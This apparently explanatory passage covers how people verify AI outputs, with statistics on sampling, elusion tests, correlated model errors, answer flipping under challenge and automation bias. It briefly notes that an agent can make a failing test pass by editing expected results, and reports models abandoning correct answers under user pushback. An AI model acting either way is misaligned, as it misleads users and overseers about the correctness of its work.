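The formulas assume that the curator picks cards at random, but many people start at the top. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a database in which a language model recorded 39 kinds of information about plants and animals. The team drew 400 entries to audit, covering all 39 kinds. The lead researcher rated the first 50, which were all about toxicity to pets or people, and accepted every one. Those ratings are decent evidence that the model gets toxicity right, but they provide no evidence about the other 37 kinds. The team also drew the 400 entries only from those in which the model had high confidence.

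The opening of a long text can also be unrepresentative. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) divided AI-written summaries into fifths and scored how well the source supported the claims in each. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote long summaries of the longest Wikipedia texts in the test, the average score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Someone who checked only the opening would overestimate how well the source supported the rest. But Mistral 7B often scored lowest at the start, so the pattern depends on the model. The tests covered only small, older models.

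People also prefer items that are quick to check. The curator may pick neatly written cards, which the chatbot is also more likely to read correctly. Suppose 80% of the cards are neat, and the chatbot misreads 1% of the neat cards and 20% of the untidy ones. The overall error rate is 4.8%, but a curator who checks only neat cards would estimate it at 1%.

Spot checks can also miss errors because errors cluster in some answers. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 answers with ten claims each, and 10% of the claims are wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, checking every claim in one answer has a 65% chance of finding at least one. If they all fall in 20 answers, with five wrong claims in each, the chance is only 20%. Checking one random claim in each of ten answers would bring it back to about 65%. Finding one error is also a good reason to check the rest of that answer, because in the clustered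 example half of its claims are wrong.

Errors within an answer can cluster because a model builds on what it has already written. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (*From Architecture to Output*, 2026) took 111 answers that contained a wrong fact, replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one, and had the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors by about as much, so they depended on the earlier text, but not simply on whether it was true.

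Finally, people often stop checking after a few successes, like the researcher who looked up one quotation, found it correct and skipped the next two. If 10% of outputs are wrong, someone who checks three has a 73% chance of seeing no errors. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI system for reviewing research literature, and 22 of them said afterwards that they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. They might be more careful with a review of their own, but a short trial could not have given them good reason to trust the system that much.

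### When a targeted check is better

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 51% of respondents said they verify outputs selectively, and one checked only answers that seemed wrong or unclear. Selective checking can be good for finding errors, but it doesn't measure the error rate well.

Suppose ten of 200 transcriptions are wrong, and six of those ten are among the 20 that look odd. Checking the odd-looking 20 finds six mistakes, while checking 20 at random finds one on average. The targeted check is better for a curator who wants to fix as many mistakes as possible in limited time. It is also better when some mistakes would do far more harm than others, so the tenant with the lease summary should look up the notice clause before any randomly chosen sentence.

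A curator who checks only the 20 odd-looking transcriptions in a set of 200 might find that 30% are wrong when the error rate for the whole set is 5%. The curator can't calculate the overall rate from the 30% without knowing how many of the ordinary-looking transcriptions are wrong. Even if all 20 had been correct, the other 180 might not have been. Targeted checks also depend on the curator's idea of what a mistake looks like, so they will keep missing any kind the curator hasn't thought of.

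The curator can get both benefits by checking the 20 transcriptions that look odd and a random 30 of the other 180. If one of the 30 is wrong, that suggests about six mistakes among the 180. With the six among the odd ones, that makes about 12 in all, or 6%. This estimate is very rough because it rests on one mistake in the sample, but it covers the transcriptions that looked fine.

People can also use a language model to select what they check. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) covers two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas, some of them wrong. Reviewing every pair by hand takes too long for large collections, so a model first checks whether each formula matches its sentence and proposes a correction if it doesn't. People then concentrate on the pairs most likely to contain errors. This saves time only to the extent that the model flags the right pairs. A random check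 of the pairs it approved would show how many errors it missed.

### Sampling what the AI discarded

In US lawsuits, each side has to hand over documents relevant to the case, sometimes out of millions. Software, now including language models, sorts the documents, and nobody may read the ones it discards. In an *elusion test*, lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many are relevant.

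The *elusion rate* is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the review found. People often confuse the two, but they can differ widely. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 100,000 of a million documents are relevant. (Three of the paper's five authors work for Relativity, which sells document review software.) The AI selects 100,000 documents, of which 55% are relevant, and discards 900,000, of which 5% are relevant. The elusion rate is therefore 5%, while recall is 55%.

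- Relevant documents found: 55% of 100,000 = 55,000
- Relevant documents missed: 5% of 900,000 = 45,000
- Recall: 55,000 / 100,000 = 55%

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discarded documents can make recall look too high, and recommends sampling the selected ones as well. In its example, the review missed nearly half of the relevant documents even though the elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, was only 5%. A lawyer who assumed that all 100,000 selected documents were relevant would add the 45,000 missed ones and calculate a recall of 100,000/145,000, or 69%.

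The estimates are also imprecise when relevant documents are rare. In another example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a collection of 500,000 documents contains about 10,000 relevant ones. Lawyers sample 1,500 of the 491,500 discarded documents and find ten relevant ones, which gives an elusion rate of 0.67% and about 3,300 missed documents. Estimated recall is then 67%, with a margin of error from 41% to 83%. That range is too narrow because the calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the 10,000 figure, which came from an earlier sample.

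Ahmadia and colleagues recommend hiding the AI's classifications from the people who read the sample. Afterwards, the readers can review where they disagreed with the AI and change their minds, as long as they log the changes. Readers also make errors, and the article cites a study in which human reviewers found only about 55% of relevant documents. If the lawyers in the second example were no better, the sample would contain about 18 relevant documents rather than the ten they found.

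Sampling discarded documents can show roughly how many relevant ones were missed without finding most of them, as happened in a patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. In *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, Favro (2023) estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained among the 662,502 discarded. O2COOL then proposed a search for emails that mentioned fans, necks and either of two named people. That search found 28 documents, all relevant and none of them in the sample.

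This result is consistent with the elusion test, although Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle such disputes, thought it raised doubts about the test. A random sample of 2,397 from 662,502 documents has only about a 10% chance of including any of a particular 28, and 28 is well within the estimated 530 missed. A better objection is that the elusion rate looked reassuring even though those 530 far outnumbered the 54 documents Deal Genius had produced from the searches under test. The discarded pile also included many emails from outside the relevant dates, which lowered the rate without reducing the number missed. Favro ordered Deal Genius to review the results of one more targeted search, which had found 18 further documents.

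End users can use the same method to look for omissions. Instead of going through the whole lease, the tenant could pick five clauses at random and check whether the summary leaves out any that it should have mentioned. If the lease has 60 clauses and the summary wrongly omits three, the tenant has a 23% chance of catching an omission. That is too low to rely on, though the check would catch a summary that had skipped half the lease.

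### How deployers judge their systems

Deployers see many outputs and could sample them in this way, but few seem to be that systematic. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) reports a survey of people who build agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. It covers answers about 86 systems in use or on trial, along with interviews with 20 teams. Of the 31 people who answered a question about how they evaluate their systems, 74% reported human checks, 52% had a language model judge the outputs, and 42% used fixed rules. With so few respondents, the 74% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Respondents could also choose several methods, so the answers don't establish the abstract's claim that people rely mainly on human checks.

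Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and trying different versions with users. Some had good reasons. Regulated fields have little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. The consequences of a mistake can also take a long time to appear. One team gets feedback on its insurance agent from financial losses and delays in approving patients' treatment.

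Two teams combined targeted and random checks. A language model scored its confidence in each response, experts reviewed the low-scoring ones, and the teams sampled some of the high-scoring ones at random. The random sample could catch wrong responses with high scores, which the targeted review would have missed.

In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Twelve described starting with "vibe checks", in which they try the system and see how the answers feel. One called these checks irreplaceable, but only three could explain at all clearly what they do. The clearest account came from the designer of a creative writing assistant, who ran the same prompt for different characters, judged whether each line would sound like a real person if spoken aloud, and recorded scores out of ten in a spreadsheet.

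Van der Maden and colleagues regard vibe checks as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable systems, not as a failure of method. This is persuasive for story dialogue, where the reader's reaction is most of what matters. It is less persuasive for a participant's medical transcription system, where one wrong word can reverse the meaning of a clinical report without changing how the report feels. Vibe checks can at least help a team decide what to measure. One participant used them to decide what to look for, then generated many more responses under different settings for users to rate.

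Individual users choose between models in a similar way. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers and found that 82% had "vibe-tested" a model, most often by giving it tasks from their own work or comparing two models' answers side by side. Correctness was the most common criterion (92%), followed by clarity (59%) and fit with their way of working (41%). The volunteers came from social media and nearly all had technical backgrounds, so the practice is probably less common among other users.

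It makes sense to test a model on one's own tasks, because its average performance may not carry over to them. In an experiment with simulated users, Itzhak and colleagues had language models compare answers to programming problems from a beginner's point of view. One model won 3% of its comparisons with another on the original problems, and 77% after the researchers rewrote the problems to suit a beginner. Rewording them neutrally barely changed the result.

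A handful of tasks is too small a sample to show reliably which of two models is better. Suppose one model gets 95% of a user's tasks right and another gets 85%. If the user tries ten tasks on each and grades every answer correctly, the better model scores higher 64% of the time, the two tie 25% of the time, and the worse model scores higher 11% of the time.

### Criteria that change during checking

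People checking summaries, advice or reports often work out what counts as a mistake while they read. Shankar et al. (2024) named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* They built a tool that helps people write criteria for grading a language model's outputs. They found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but that grading outputs also helps them define the criteria. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written them beforehand.

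Criteria drift, a change in the grader's standard during grading, distorts a spot check. Suppose a manager grades 50 AI-written meeting summaries and decides after the first 20 that a summary must name who agreed to do what. If 10% of summaries fail the old standard and 25% fail the new one, the manager will fail about two of the first 20 and seven or eight of the other 30. The overall failure rate will be about 19%, which is wrong by either standard. To get a usable figure, the manager has to regrade the first 20 by the new standard.

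Later work uses the same process to improve the criteria. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a system adds criteria as comparisons between answers expose new weaknesses. The added criteria often concerned evidence and whether a plan would work in practice. *RubricCraft* (2026) derives criteria from the differences between several attempts at the same task, without a user's grades. Comparing attempts can bring up questions that a reader of one attempt would not think to ask, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the attempts share.

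Written criteria also affect which errors people notice. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts judged AI answers to scholarly questions. Without prompting, they rarely caught invented citation details, and one did so only because the error was in the expert's own name. When they worked from a list of error types, some kinds of hallucination were among the errors they found most often. A list could also lead reviewers to report errors that aren't there, so a higher count doesn't by itself prove that they checked better.

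A manager needs to read some summaries before settling on criteria, but should use different ones to estimate the failure rate. Ahmadia and colleagues similarly advise lawyers to draw a new random sample for the final test, because results on documents already used to refine the AI's instructions will look too good.

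## Asking again, asking another model, and running the output

People who can't judge an answer directly can get a second result and compare the two. They can ask the same model again, ask a different model, or run the output if it is code or a calculation. A match is good evidence only when the second result would probably have been different if the first were wrong.

Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students how they identify hallucinations. Of the 96 usable comments, 46% described some form of verification. About 70% of those mentioned an outside check, such as reading lecture slides, searching for reliable sources or running the code. The other 30%, or roughly 13 comments, described going back to the same model. These are shares of comments, so they don't show how many students use each method or how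 often.

### Asking the same model again

One of these students took an answer that changes each time as a sign that the model is guessing. This is reasonable because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. If it has no good information about the year of a minor treaty and spreads its answers evenly over five years, two fresh chats will give the same year only 20% of the time. But if it has learned a wrong year and gives it 90% of the time, both chats will give that year 81% of the time, and the user will feel reassured. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that repeated answers measure the state of the model rather than the truth, since a mistake ingrained by training appears in every sample.

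Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often stable answers are wrong. Fifty-three people in a graduate computing course asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models four-option science questions, repeating the process to get 50 answers per question. In the table, an answer is stable if it came up in at least 80% of the samples. The last three rows, calculated from the paper's averages, show what would happen if a user rejected every unstable answer.

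| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer is wrong | 52% | 42% |
| Answer is stable | 77% | 59% |
| Stable answers that are wrong | 48% | 28% |
| Unstable answers that are wrong | 65% | 62% |
| Detection rate (d) | 29% | 61% |
| False alarm rate (f) | 17% | 27% |

An answer that changed between samples was a warning sign for both models, but GPT-4.1 repeated its mistakes so consistently that asking again exposed fewer than a third of them. The questions were very hard, and a few of the official answers may be wrong. On easier questions, a much larger share of stable answers would be right. Claude Opus 4.7 also repeated mistakes, and 36% of its stable answers were wrong in a smaller test with ten samples per question.

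Agreement was more informative on competition maths problems, whose answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong guesses seldom match. For GPT-4.1 mini, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.59 on these problems and 0.30 on the science questions.

Rewording a question is a better test than repeating it. When Ding shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1 kept choosing the same one on only 56% of the questions, so some of its consistency came from the order of the list. Instead of asking for the summary again, the tenant with the lease could ask how much notice a tenant has to give. Even then, the model could misread the clause the same way both times.

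Some students also ask the model how confident it is. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested this with four models on 200 maths and reasoning questions. A model's stated confidence, from 1 to 100, was added to its score when it was right and subtracted when it was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 13,795 points, which the paper takes as a sign of good calibration. But with 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, it would have scored 13,800 by answering "100" every time. Its score reflects its accuracy and gives no reason to think its stated confidence would help a user find the 31 mistakes. GPT-5.2 scored 8,543, well above the 6,600 it would have got by always answering "100", so it must have given a confidence below 100 for at least some of its mistakes.

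### Challenging an answer

Asking "Are you sure?" in the same chat is a different kind of check, because the model responds to the user's doubt as well as to the question. Saadat and Nemzer tried this and, separately, "You are wrong!" on the same 200 questions. Neither message gave the model new information about the problem.

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right answers dropped | "Are you sure?": wrong answers repaired | "You are wrong!": right answers dropped | "You are wrong!": wrong answers repaired |
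|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 dropped more than half of its right answers in response to mild doubt, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its answers when doubted but changed them when flatly contradicted. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that training on human ratings teaches models to defer to users. Newer models have replaced these and may respond differently.

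Whether a challenge improves accuracy depends on how often the model was wrong to begin with. Lee (2026) gives a rule for this in *Room to Reconsider*. Let k be the share of right answers that the model drops and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs. With an error rate of e, a challenge raises accuracy when

e × r > (1 − e) × k

so the break-even error rate is k/(k + r). For "Are you sure?", this works out at about 5% for Gemini 3 Pro, which was wrong on 15.5% of the questions and so gained from the challenge. For GPT-5.2 it is about 86%, so the challenge would have helped only if nearly all of its answers had been wrong.

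Lee's own experiments used small open-weight models and the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models corrected far more of their mistakes when the reply could be long enough to rework the problem. When Qwen3-4B had to answer within 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its accuracy rose from 66% to about 72%.

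Even with long replies, a challenge can spoil more answers than it corrects when the model is usually right. At Qwen3-4B's rates, challenging 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, would correct 4.3 and spoil 12.2. The two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) did worse under various kinds of pushback, dropping 42% and 43% of their right answers and correcting only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones.

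Users can't learn much from an apology either. OLMo-2 7B, another model Lee tested, opened about 80% of its replies by conceding that the user had a point, but abandoned only about 20% of its correct answers.

Users don't know k or r for their chatbot, so they should treat a reversal as a reason to check the answer elsewhere, not as a correction. Asking in a new chat avoids the problem because there is no earlier answer for the model to repeat or reverse.

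### Asking a different model

A second model could catch mistakes that the first one repeats every time. How many it catches depends on how often both make the same mistake. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, and each question has three possible wrong answers. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, both are wrong on 1% of questions and give the same wrong answer on a third of those, so comparing their answers misses about 3% of the first model's mistakes. If instead both are wrong on 6% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 5%, the comparison misses half of the first model's mistakes.

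| Of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models are right | 810 | 860 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 3.3 | 50 |
| Their answers differ | 186.7 | 90 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 0.4% | 5.5% |

When two models' errors are independent, an answer they agree on is very unlikely to be wrong, but when their errors are correlated, agreement only cuts the error rate from 10% to 5.5%. A user who accepts the first model's answer only when the second agrees catches 97% of the first model's errors if the errors are independent and 50% if they are correlated. Disagreement is still a useful warning when errors are correlated, because the first model is wrong in 50 of the 90 cases where the answers differ.

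Real models are much closer to the second case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the paper compared 349 models. When two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random picking.

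If the two models in the example gave the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both got wrong, 4% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. This still assumes that both are wrong on 6% of questions, which can't be inferred from the 60% figure.

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Someone who switches from one leading chatbot to another may therefore get a less independent second opinion than they would expect from the different names.

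*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a user without an answer key couldn't have known which one.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which of 38 models fail together. They measured the similarity of two models' texts by how well a compression program could shrink them together, after allowing for which characters the texts used. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar texts and 0.086 for the pairs with the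 least similar. How similar the texts were in meaning made almost no difference. A deployer could use this measure to choose a second model, but it is too much work for someone with a single question.

Averaging more numerical estimates helps less when their errors are correlated. If the errors in n answers all correlate at ρ, their average is about as good as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.591 between different small models estimating rough quantities, so thirty answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

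In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes their three forecasts worth about 1.2 independent ones. The correlation probably overstates how much the models share mistakes. If two forecasters sensibly give an event a 70% chance and it happens, both are off by 30 points, though neither made a mistake. But human forecasters face the same kind of uncertainty, and the paper cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among them.

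#### Showing the second model the first answer

These figures all come from models that answered separately. Many people instead paste one model's answer into another and ask whether it is right, and the second model may then adopt the first one's mistake. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and showed it an argument for a wrong option. Seven models switched away from between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. The researchers had turned off extended reasoning, which might have made some of the models less likely to switch.

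*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model more readily adopts a wrong answer when that answer resembles the mistakes it tends to make anyway. Showing a second model the first one's answer is therefore riskier when the two tend to make the same mistakes. It is safer to give the second model only the question and compare the two answers without its help.

That isn't always practical, for instance with a long report. The second model then has to act as a checker, and it may have trouble with the same outputs that people find hard to check. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge each other's solutions. The models caught fewer errors when a stronger model had made them. Better problem-solvers were generally better checkers, but on some problems GPT-4o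 helped no more than Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model.

People who can't inspect a result themselves have the strongest reason to ask another model. In *I'm Always a Little Skeptical of It*, Perera, Ananthanarayan and colleagues (2026) observed 12 blind people using AI tools to analyse or edit spreadsheets. Nine passed one AI's output to another, especially to check charts and formatting. Sometimes both models failed in the same way, and their agreement made participants confident in a wrong result.

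### Running code and recomputing numbers

Running a program is different from asking another model, because the computer executes the code exactly as written, however plausible it looks. One of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students described code for an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board, that looked correct but didn't work when tested. A test run quickly exposes misspelled commands, missing files and calls to functions that don't exist.

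A program that runs without an error message can still be wrong. Suppose a charity's treasurer asks a chatbot for a program that calculates the average amount each donor gave last year. The charity received 400 donations from 100 donors, worth £20,000 in total, so the answer should be £200. Three versions of the program all run smoothly:

- **Wrong requirement:** the program divides by the number of donations instead of the number of donors, and reports £50.
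- **Silent data error:** someone typed five of the donations as "1,200", with a comma. The program can't read these as numbers, so it skips them and loses £6,000. The five donors also made smaller gifts, so the program still counts 100 donors and reports £140.
- **Insecure code:** the program reports £200, but it also has a search box that passes whatever people type straight to the database. A stranger could type a command that lists every donor's address.

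The treasurer might notice that £50 is too low, but £140 is as believable as £200. The security flaw doesn't affect the answer, so the treasurer could run the program every month for years without finding it. To find it, someone has to read the code with attacks in mind or test it with malicious input.

Recomputing a number helps most when the second calculation uses a different source. Running the program again on the same file will give £140 again, but adding up the bank statements gives £20,000, which doesn't match the program's total of £14,000.

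#### Checking the procedure and checking the data

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu and colleagues asked data analysts to verify AI-generated analyses of real datasets. The analysts often began by working out what the AI had done, reading its description of the steps and confirming details in the code. Once they noticed a problem, they tended to turn to the data and check whether the resulting values made sense.

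Reading the procedure and checking the data catch different mistakes. Reading the procedure would show the treasurer that the program divides by the number of donations. It would be less likely to expose the skipped entries, because a line that ignores unreadable values looks reasonable. Checking the data would reveal them at once, because the program used only 395 of the 400 donations in the file. Analysts who look at the data only after something seems wrong could miss errors like this. Counting the rows before and after each step takes a few seconds, and analysts can do it even when they don't suspect a mistake.

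Spreadsheets present the same difficulty, which *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) calls the "problem of confidence". People usually build a spreadsheet model for a problem that nobody has modelled before, so they have no earlier result to compare it with. Auditing software can find some errors but not all. The paper also says each input should have its own cell and formulas should contain no fixed numbers.

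A spreadsheet with that layout is easier to test, because the user can change one input and check whether the result changes by the right amount. If an existing donor gives another £100, the average per donor should rise by £1. In the version that divides by donations, it rises by about 12p, so the treasurer can spot the mistake without knowing the correct average. The version that skips five donations passes this test because its result also rises by £1.

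People working with AI agents miss many issues even when they are looking for them. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people checked spreadsheets that an agent had produced, using either an ordinary interface or one that helped them follow and redirect the agent's steps. They found an average of 1.75 issues per session with the ordinary interface and 2.12 with the other. Success rates were similar, at 50% and 53%, so finding more issues did not clearly lead to better final results.

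Checking a result also requires some way to perceive it. The blind participants in the study by Perera and colleagues used screen readers, which read a spreadsheet cell by cell. All 12 did some checking, and they never fully trusted the output. They sorted columns, searched for values, inspected individual cells and asked the AI for its code or reasoning. Of the 18 errors the researchers observed, 15 were visual, such as missing charts and wrong colours. Participants missed about half of the visual errors because they lacked tools that could detect them. Some used apps that describe images, but a screenshot leaves out whatever is off the screen. All but one of the 12 participants said they would ask a sighted person to check visual work.

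#### Tests written by the same model

Programmers often check code with *tests*, small cases whose correct output they already know. For the treasurer's program, a test might have Ann giving £10 and £30 and Ben giving £20. The two donors gave £60 in total, so the average per donor is £30.

Many people also have the model write the tests. If the model took "average per donor" to mean the average donation, its test will expect £60/3, or £20. The program also returns £20, so the test passes. More tests based on the same misreading would catch slips in the code, such as a sum that leaves out the last row, but they can't show that the model misunderstood the request.

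A model can misread a task the same way twice, even when it writes the two attempts separately. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had language models write formal specifications, which state precisely what a program must do. On one set of programming tasks, when two specifications in the same formal language were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning about 25% of the time. Using two different formal languages reduced this only to 22%. On another set of tasks, the same change reduced it from 10% to 6%. Most pairs of wrong specifications therefore disagreed, and comparing them would have revealed a problem. But a match alone doesn't show that both specifications are right. Even a computer-checked proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is what the user wanted.

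Developers who review an agent's code should therefore read the tests as closely as the program, including any changes to existing tests, because an agent can make a failing test pass by changing the expected result. If the treasurer works out the £30 by hand before seeing the program or its tests, the model's misreading can't influence the figure, and the program's £20 won't match it.

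## Automation bias and the acceptance of wrong suggestions

The treasurer who works out £30 by hand can compare that figure with the program's answer. Most people see the AI's answer first, and it can replace the one they would have reached themselves. Researchers who study automation bias in pilots and doctors distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an *omission error*, someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a *commission error*, someone follows the machine's wrong advice, either without checking other evidence or despite it.

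Suppose the tenant asks a chatbot to list every clause in the lease that favours the landlord. If the list leaves out the notice clause and the tenant never finds it, that is an omission error. If the chatbot wrongly says the tenant can leave on three months' notice, and the tenant rents another flat relying on that, it is a commission error.

### A flight simulator with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested 80 students on a simulated flying task. Half had a computer aid that monitored the instruments, announced events and told them what to do. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed one button when the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed another when a gauge went into the red. They had to respond to 100 events over eight flights of about eight minutes each. The researchers told the students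 with the aid that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

The aid gave no output for six events and a wrong instruction for six others. The figures below come from Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, which describes the same experiment.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 94% | 82% |
| Missed events among the six the aid did not announce | 41% | 3% |
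| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 65% | not applicable |
| Overall score out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(A "missed" event is one with no response at all, while a correct response had to be the right one, so the 3% and the 82% are not on the same scale.)

Over all 100 events, the students with the aid scored five points higher than those without it. The published abstract says the students without the aid did better, which is true of the events on which the aid failed. The aid failed on 12% of events. If the gains and losses per event stayed the same, it would have had to fail on more than about 20% to lower the overall score. But that score counts all events equally, and a real pilot would accept many late radio calls to avoid missing one engine fire.

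The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of the events it should have, when it actually announced 94%. Those who reported more failures by the aid made fewer errors, perhaps because they had been watching the gauges and saw it fail.

Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which professional pilots also followed a false warning. Before the flight, they were reminded that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the warning system falsely indicated a fire, nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

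### Why people stop looking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain complacency mainly by where people direct their attention. If an aid is usually right, checking the gauges behind it rarely turns up anything, while a competing manual task, such as tracking with a joystick, needs a correction every second or so. People therefore attend to the joystick and miss the aid's rare failures, so nothing prompts them to start watching the gauges again. In the studies they reviewed, complacency appeared when manual tasks competed with the automated one. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not cure it.

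The account only partly fits the flight simulator results. Students with the aid seem to have watched the gauges less, which should have left them more attention for the joystick, but they did not follow the target significantly better than students without it. They also found the task just as difficult and reported just as much effort.

People can also accept a wrong suggestion after looking at evidence against it. They may glance at a gauge without taking in what it shows, or take it in and believe the computer anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* uses the term *weak* automation bias for people who don't consult easily available contrary evidence, and *strong* automation bias for people who know of the evidence and follow the machine regardless. Making sources easier to open might help only the first group. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues with the fictional AI Theta, most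 people who opened a source for a wrong answer still didn't reach the right one.

In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 studies of automation bias, many of them from healthcare and aviation. In the clinical studies that could be pooled, wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with having no computer. A doctor who would get 20% of such cases wrong alone would therefore get about 25% wrong with the computer's advice.

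Competition between tasks can't fully explain automation bias, because someone reading a chatbot's answer usually has no other task to do at the same time. In a 2017 review of 40 studies, Lyell and Coiera found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis, and when the machine's advice was complicated to verify. A doctor can see at a glance whether a gauge is in the red, but verifying a diagnosis means going back over the symptoms and weighing the alternatives, which is most of the work of making one. Verifying the lease summary likewise takes most of the work of writing it. However, few of the 40 studies reported a statistical test against a group without automation.

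Most research on automation bias predates chatbots. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and still described research on modern AI at work as limited. Four recent experiments help fill this gap.

### Doctors and teachers

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% chose to use ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received its recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six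 cases. Three physicians who did not know which doctor was in which group then scored the answers.

Doctors given only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with sound recommendations and 76.1% in the group with some flawed ones. Both groups received sound recommendations on three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on those, the group given flawed recommendations scored about 23 points lower on the other three.

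No group worked without AI, so some of that drop may reflect help the second group didn't get, rather than harm from the errors. Every group also took the course, which clearly didn't make doctors immune to the errors, but they might have done worse without it.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which the error was much easier to see. The researchers showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece one student's work, with a list marking each of the five answers right or wrong. Each teacher also saw a proposed score of 5 out of 10, labeled as coming from either a colleague or an AI system. The fair score was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were right, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The teachers then gave their own scores, and the researchers measured how far each was from the fair score, a distance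 they call the grading fairness gap.

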